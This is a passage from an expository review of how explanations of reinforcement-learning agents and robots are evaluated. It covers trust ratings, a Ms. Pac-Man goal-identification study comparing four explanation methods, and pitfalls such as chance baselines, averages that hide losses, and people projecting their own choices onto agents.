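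The comparison between explaining and taking advice is thus based on ten people who saw both. Participants learned that the car could take advice, but they also saw it stop where it had previously failed, so they may have trusted it more just because it drove better. To separate the two effects, another group could watch the same improvement after a software update, with no mention of advice.

Even if advice caused the extra trust, that trust would be justified only under certain conditions. A passenger who tells the car that the light is red has done the part of the job that the car got wrong. The car may be safer with an attentive passenger, but someone who has watched it miss a red light in the rain should trust it less to drive alone in bad weather. A single trust rating can't separate trust in the car with a passenger's help from trust in the car alone.

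### When more trust is justified

Walker and colleagues (2018) regard both too much and too little trust in partly automated cars as major problems, so an explanation of an unreliable car should lower trust in it.

The UCLA study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Every participant saw the same robot succeed once and fail once, so it was equally reliable for the group that rated it 83 and the group that rated it 72, and either rating might have been closer to the truth. Because the robot succeeded less often as the locks became more complex, the researchers could have run a better test by asking for a separate rating for each bottle. A good explanation would then have raised trust for the plain cap relative to the pinch lock. Berkeley's study of critical states allowed this kind of comparison because it used a better and a worse driving agent.

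An explanation's effect on trust may also fade. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), people supervised a robot while doing a second task. An explanation affected their trust at first, but after several trials those who had received one trusted the robot as much as those who had not. These changes appeared only in how people handled the two tasks, not in their survey answers. The UCLA and Berkeley studies both relied on ratings given after a few short videos.

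An explanation gives people a better reason to trust a system if it helps them act before something goes wrong. LeMasurier and colleagues (2024) compared robots that explained failures afterwards with robots that predicted problems and explained them in advance. People trusted the robots that predicted problems more and found their explanations clearer and more timely. A warning before the robot attempts a pinch lock would let someone open the bottle by hand, if the robot can predict which locks it is likely to fail on.

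## Comparing explanation methods on the same test

Causal explanations helped people predict an agent in StarCraft II, while reward bars did not help people predict a tank agent overall. The two studies were too different to show which method is better. Most studies compare one new method with no explanation or with an alternative that the researchers built themselves. For example, Boggess and colleagues found no existing way to answer questions about a team of independent agents, so they made a baseline by merging separate explanations for each agent.

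In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested four existing explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) methods on the same agents, with the same people and the same question. They cite a survey of 74 papers in the field, only 16 of which included any user study.

### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with its own reward:

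- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step without losing a life
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step alive

No sensible player would try to lose a life, but the researchers included this goal because anyone debugging an agent must be able to recognise irrational behaviour.

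Each question presented a moment in the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and participants chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. The explanations were:

- **Similar clip:** a video of what the agent did from a similar moment in its training
- **Reward forecast:** a text and chart of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps
- **Next action:** a sentence stating what the agent would do next
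- **Saliency map:** a map made with SARFA, the method that had helped chess players solve puzzles

One hundred people recruited online answered four questions for each kind of explanation, in random order. They rated their confidence in every answer, and afterwards rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. In the table, confident answers are those that people marked "confident" or "very confident".

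| Explanation | Correct goal | Confident answers | Confident answers that were correct | Ease of identifying the goal | Help in understanding the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clip | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The clips did best by a wide margin. Everyone used all four kinds of explanation, so differences between participants can't account for the result. Even with clips, accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the agent that hunted ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots, which people often mistook for the ghost hunter.

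Most of the reward forecast's advantage over guessing came from one goal. Only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative reward forecasts, so people could recognise it by the minus sign. They identified it 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals.

With the next-action sentence, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. However, they chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers to these questions, perhaps because they assumed that an agent would want to stay alive. Someone who guessed "survive" at random that often would identify this agent 36% of the time, so the fair baseline for this goal is 36% rather than 25%.

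For every goal, people who saw saliency maps gave a wrong answer more often than the right one. Their overall score of 22.5% is close enough to the 25% expected from guessing that it could be due to chance. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, their most common guess was that it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the network relies on different parts of the screen for a given goal than viewers expect.

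The question favoured explanations that cover more than one decision. A single move to the left is compatible with all four goals, whereas a clip may show Ms. Pac-Man heading straight into a ghost. The experiment had no condition with an ordinary video of the agent, so it can't show whether choosing a similar moment from training helped more than watching the agent play. It also doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that saliency maps can expose an agent that reads hint pixels, because detecting such an agent is a different task.

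Some of the low scores may be due to the survey rather than the explanations. Participants could continue after getting just one of two introductory comprehension questions right, the survey had no later attention checks, and several people said they found the task or the explanations confusing.

### Confidence and satisfaction

People's confidence roughly tracked their accuracy only when they saw clips. With clips, 60% of their very confident answers were right, compared with 31% of their unconfident ones. With the next-action sentence, only 21% of their very confident answers were right, slightly worse than guessing.

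Ratings of the explanations were no more reliable. People rated the next-action sentence almost as high as the clips for helping them understand the agent's goal, although their accuracy in identifying the goal with it was close to chance. The reward forecast came second in accuracy but last on every rating. Within each method, people's ratings also did not correlate with how many goals they identified. Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports shouldn't be used to judge whether an explanation works.

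Ratings matched performance in only one of two studies by Boggess and colleagues. In their study of team summaries, people answered more questions correctly with the new method but rated it higher only for completeness, even though the researchers told them how accurate their answers were before asking for ratings. In a second study, with 21 people, new explanations that answered "when," "why not" and "what" questions about the robots' behavior raised both the number of correct answers and all seven ratings. A researcher who collected only ratings could not have told whether they matched performance.

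Ratings also need a baseline. The strategy gamers in Zhang and colleagues' study rated causal graphs above 4 out of 5 on average on every trust question, but they did not rate the SHAP scores they had used for comparison.

### A proposal for objective measures

The goal-identification experiment applied an idea from Gyevnar and Towers, who called in January 2025 for objective measures in studies of explainable agents. They wanted researchers to measure "actionability", an explanation's ability to change what people do, and to choose the measure to suit the explanation's purpose.

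Besides tests of predicting actions and goals, researchers have proposed a counterfactual test for debugging. In their world of soldiers and skeletons, a participant might have to say which change, such as removing the nearest skeleton or moving the villager, would make the soldier act differently. They can check the answer by making the change and running the agent. However, the test doesn't suit methods that show counterfactuals, because the explanation may contain the answer.

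For teamwork, the proposed measures are the team's score and the number of conflicts, such as two agents blocking each other or attempting the same job. Another proposed measure is how long people take, which is a rough and noisy sign of mental effort. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, people took about as long to give right answers as wrong ones with three of the four explanations.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a baseline condition without an explanation. They suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action could sometimes serve as this baseline. The saliency maps in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment brought no benefit over it.

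The proposal still includes ratings because they may predict whether people will adopt an explanation. Comparing ratings with test results can also reveal explanations that leave people confident but wrong. The table shows what the most common measures can and can't establish.

| Measure | What a high score is evidence of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Next-action prediction | People can anticipate single decisions | The action may be obvious, or reveal little about the agent's purpose |
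| Goal identification | People can tell what the agent learned to achieve | One goal may have a giveaway, and people favour goals that seem sensible |
| Choice of the better agent | People can compare agents for a job | Guessing gives 50%, and people may apply their own idea of good play |
| Satisfaction rating | People like the explanation and may use it | People can like an explanation that teaches them nothing |

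### Easy questions and lucky guesses

A high prediction score is weak evidence for an explanation method if people could predict the agent without an explanation. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a Ms. Pac-Man agent that took the same action in all 173,506 states they recorded. A person could predict its actions perfectly after watching it for a minute, with any explanation or none.

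*Self-CTRL* (2026), which deals with language models, uses a score that addresses this problem. It credits a model's explanation only for behaviour that an observer could not predict without it. One kind of training made the models more predictable, raising the observer's accuracy without the explanation from 73.0% to 78.5%. This left less for the explanations to add, so judging them by the increase in raw accuracy would have overstated their value. In a study of game agents, a group without explanations serves the same purpose. But this comparison can't show whether explanations help with questions that everyone gets right, because no explanation can improve on a perfect score.

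The chance level also differs between tests. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants predict only whether an agent will go up or down, so guessing gives 50%. If people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options, researchers can estimate the share who know:

share who know = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

For the clips in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, this gives (0.53 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 37%. In the study that combined HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries with saliency maps, people with summaries alone chose the better of two Pac-Man agents 70% of the time, which gives (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 40%. The estimated knowledge is nearly the same, although the raw scores differ by 17 percentage points. The formula gives only a rough estimate because people don't always guess evenly, as their preference for "survive" shows.

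Giving credit for "I don't know" also complicates the comparison. Under the 16-point scheme of the first StarCraft study, guessing at random among three actions would earn an average of 0.67 points, less than the one point for answering "I don't know". An explanation that taught people nothing would therefore raise their scores if it made them guess less often, and lower them if it made them guess more. Researchers may want to reward people for recognising what they don't know, but they need to report the number of correct predictions separately.

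### How an average can hide a loss

Combining different kinds of situation in one score can conceal harm. Suppose an explanation tells people that a drone takes the shortest route. This is true in routine flight but not in an emergency, when the drone turns away from danger. People make 100 predictions, with these invented results:

| Situation | Predictions | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it |
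|---|---|---|---|
| Routine flight | 80 | 48 (60%) | 60 (75%) |
| Emergency | 20 | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 62 (62%) | 68 (68%) |

Average accuracy rises by six points, but accuracy in emergencies falls by 30. Whether the average rises or falls depends on which questions the researcher chooses. If half the questions had been about emergencies, the same explanation would have lowered average accuracy from 65% to 57.5%.

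Anderson and colleagues scored each decision point separately and found some where no group beat chance and others where explanations seemed to hinder participants. Overall scores can hide such differences, so the breakdown by goal in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment is more informative than the overall scores.

### Predicting one's own choice

People may answer a question about an agent by asking what they would do themselves. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) measured this tendency in people's predictions about GPT-4o, a language model. In the study, 300 people made nine economic choices, such as how much money to risk or give away, and then predicted what the model would choose on a user's behalf. They earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

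In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. One problem was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each can gain more by defecting. Participants cooperated 57% of the time and expected the model to do so 51% of the time, but it cooperated only 10% of the time. Each person's predictions also followed their own choices, so people who gave away more money expected the model to be more generous. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI made better predictions.

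The same habit of expecting an agent to choose as they would could also distort people's answers in a prediction task with a game-playing agent, even though such an agent differs from a language model acting for a user. Participants can be right without having learned anything about the agent when it does what a person would do, and they will tend to be wrong when it doesn't, as with the Pac-Man agent that ignored a cherry. Researchers could first ask participants what they would do themselves, then separately analyze the situations in which the agent acts differently.

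In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer about an agent while it is still learning. After interviewing nine people, they showed 34 others videos of a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm that learned to push a box of medication to a patient. The videos came from early, middle and late in training. Participants estimated how much each robot had learned and described its goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning.

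Participants thought the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the arm later on, which matched the rewards the robots were earning. But they also credited the robots with human concerns. Some thought the arm was trying to place the medication safely for the patient, even though the researchers had explained what each robot was rewarded for. The study did not ask participants to predict the robots' actions, so it is unknown how often such ideas would have led to wrong predictions.

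Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried to keep participants' prior assumptions from affecting a prediction test. In one of two grid worlds, a taxi robot lost points for driving through mud and gained them for passing a recharging station. Participants saw mud as yellow squares and recharging stations as green hexagons, so they had to learn what each was worth from the robot's behaviour.

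### Predicting a whole path

Narayan taught 39 people by showing them examples of each robot's best path and then testing them on new maps. One group predicted the path. A second group also explained their reasoning, and a third found and corrected the mistake in a wrong path before giving the right one.

Participants had to draw the entire path, which makes a lucky guess much less likely than in a multiple-choice test. Narayan also measured regret, the reward lost by following the participant's path instead of the best one. If the best path is worth 10 points and the participant's is worth 8, the regret is 2. Unlike a count of correct answers, regret distinguishes a small error from a serious misunderstanding.

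The teaching method had no significant effect on either measure, but people did much better on the taxi task than on one with a robot that could pick up a skateboard to save energy. Narayan thinks the taxi task may have been so easy, and the skateboard task so hard, that scores had little room to change between tests.

Thirty people took a second test about a day later. The two groups that had given explanations improved slightly, and the group that hadn't got slightly worse. The thesis presents this as a sign of better retention, but the groups did not differ significantly (p = .590 for correct paths and .234 for regret). Five of the 13 people who had only explained their reasoning did not return, so the rest may have been unusually motivated.

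In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), 38 people worked with an agent on a shared task and received spoken explanations, written explanations or none. Those without explanations tended to perform better, while those with spoken explanations improved 2.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because the two groups reached about the same peak, the faster improvement may only mean that people who had to listen to explanations started from a lower level.

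### Following a decision tree

In *ReShap*, participants predict an agent's actions while looking at its apparent rules. Qian and colleagues recorded 1,000 games by each trained agent. They reduced every Ms. Pac-Man screen to 16 numbers taken from a neural network, then fitted a decision tree that reproduces the agent's choices from those numbers. Fifty people used one of these trees to work out the action in four situations, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

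An answer was correct if it matched the tree's output, so participants only had to compare numbers and follow the branches. They did not need to know anything about Ms. Pac-Man, and the tree would not have taught them much, because its features have no clear meaning, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. The first split, for example, is on whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A high score would be evidence that people can read the tree, but not that they could predict the agent without it.

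The paper charts the answers, response times and trust ratings but doesn't state an overall accuracy, and the study had no comparison group. The four questions don't match the published tree. They give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so a participant could not get past the tree's first split. The values run into the thousands, while the thresholds in the paper's worked example are all about 20 or less. Participants presumably worked with a different tree, which makes it hard to judge the paper's conclusion that its method preserves "human comprehension and trust".
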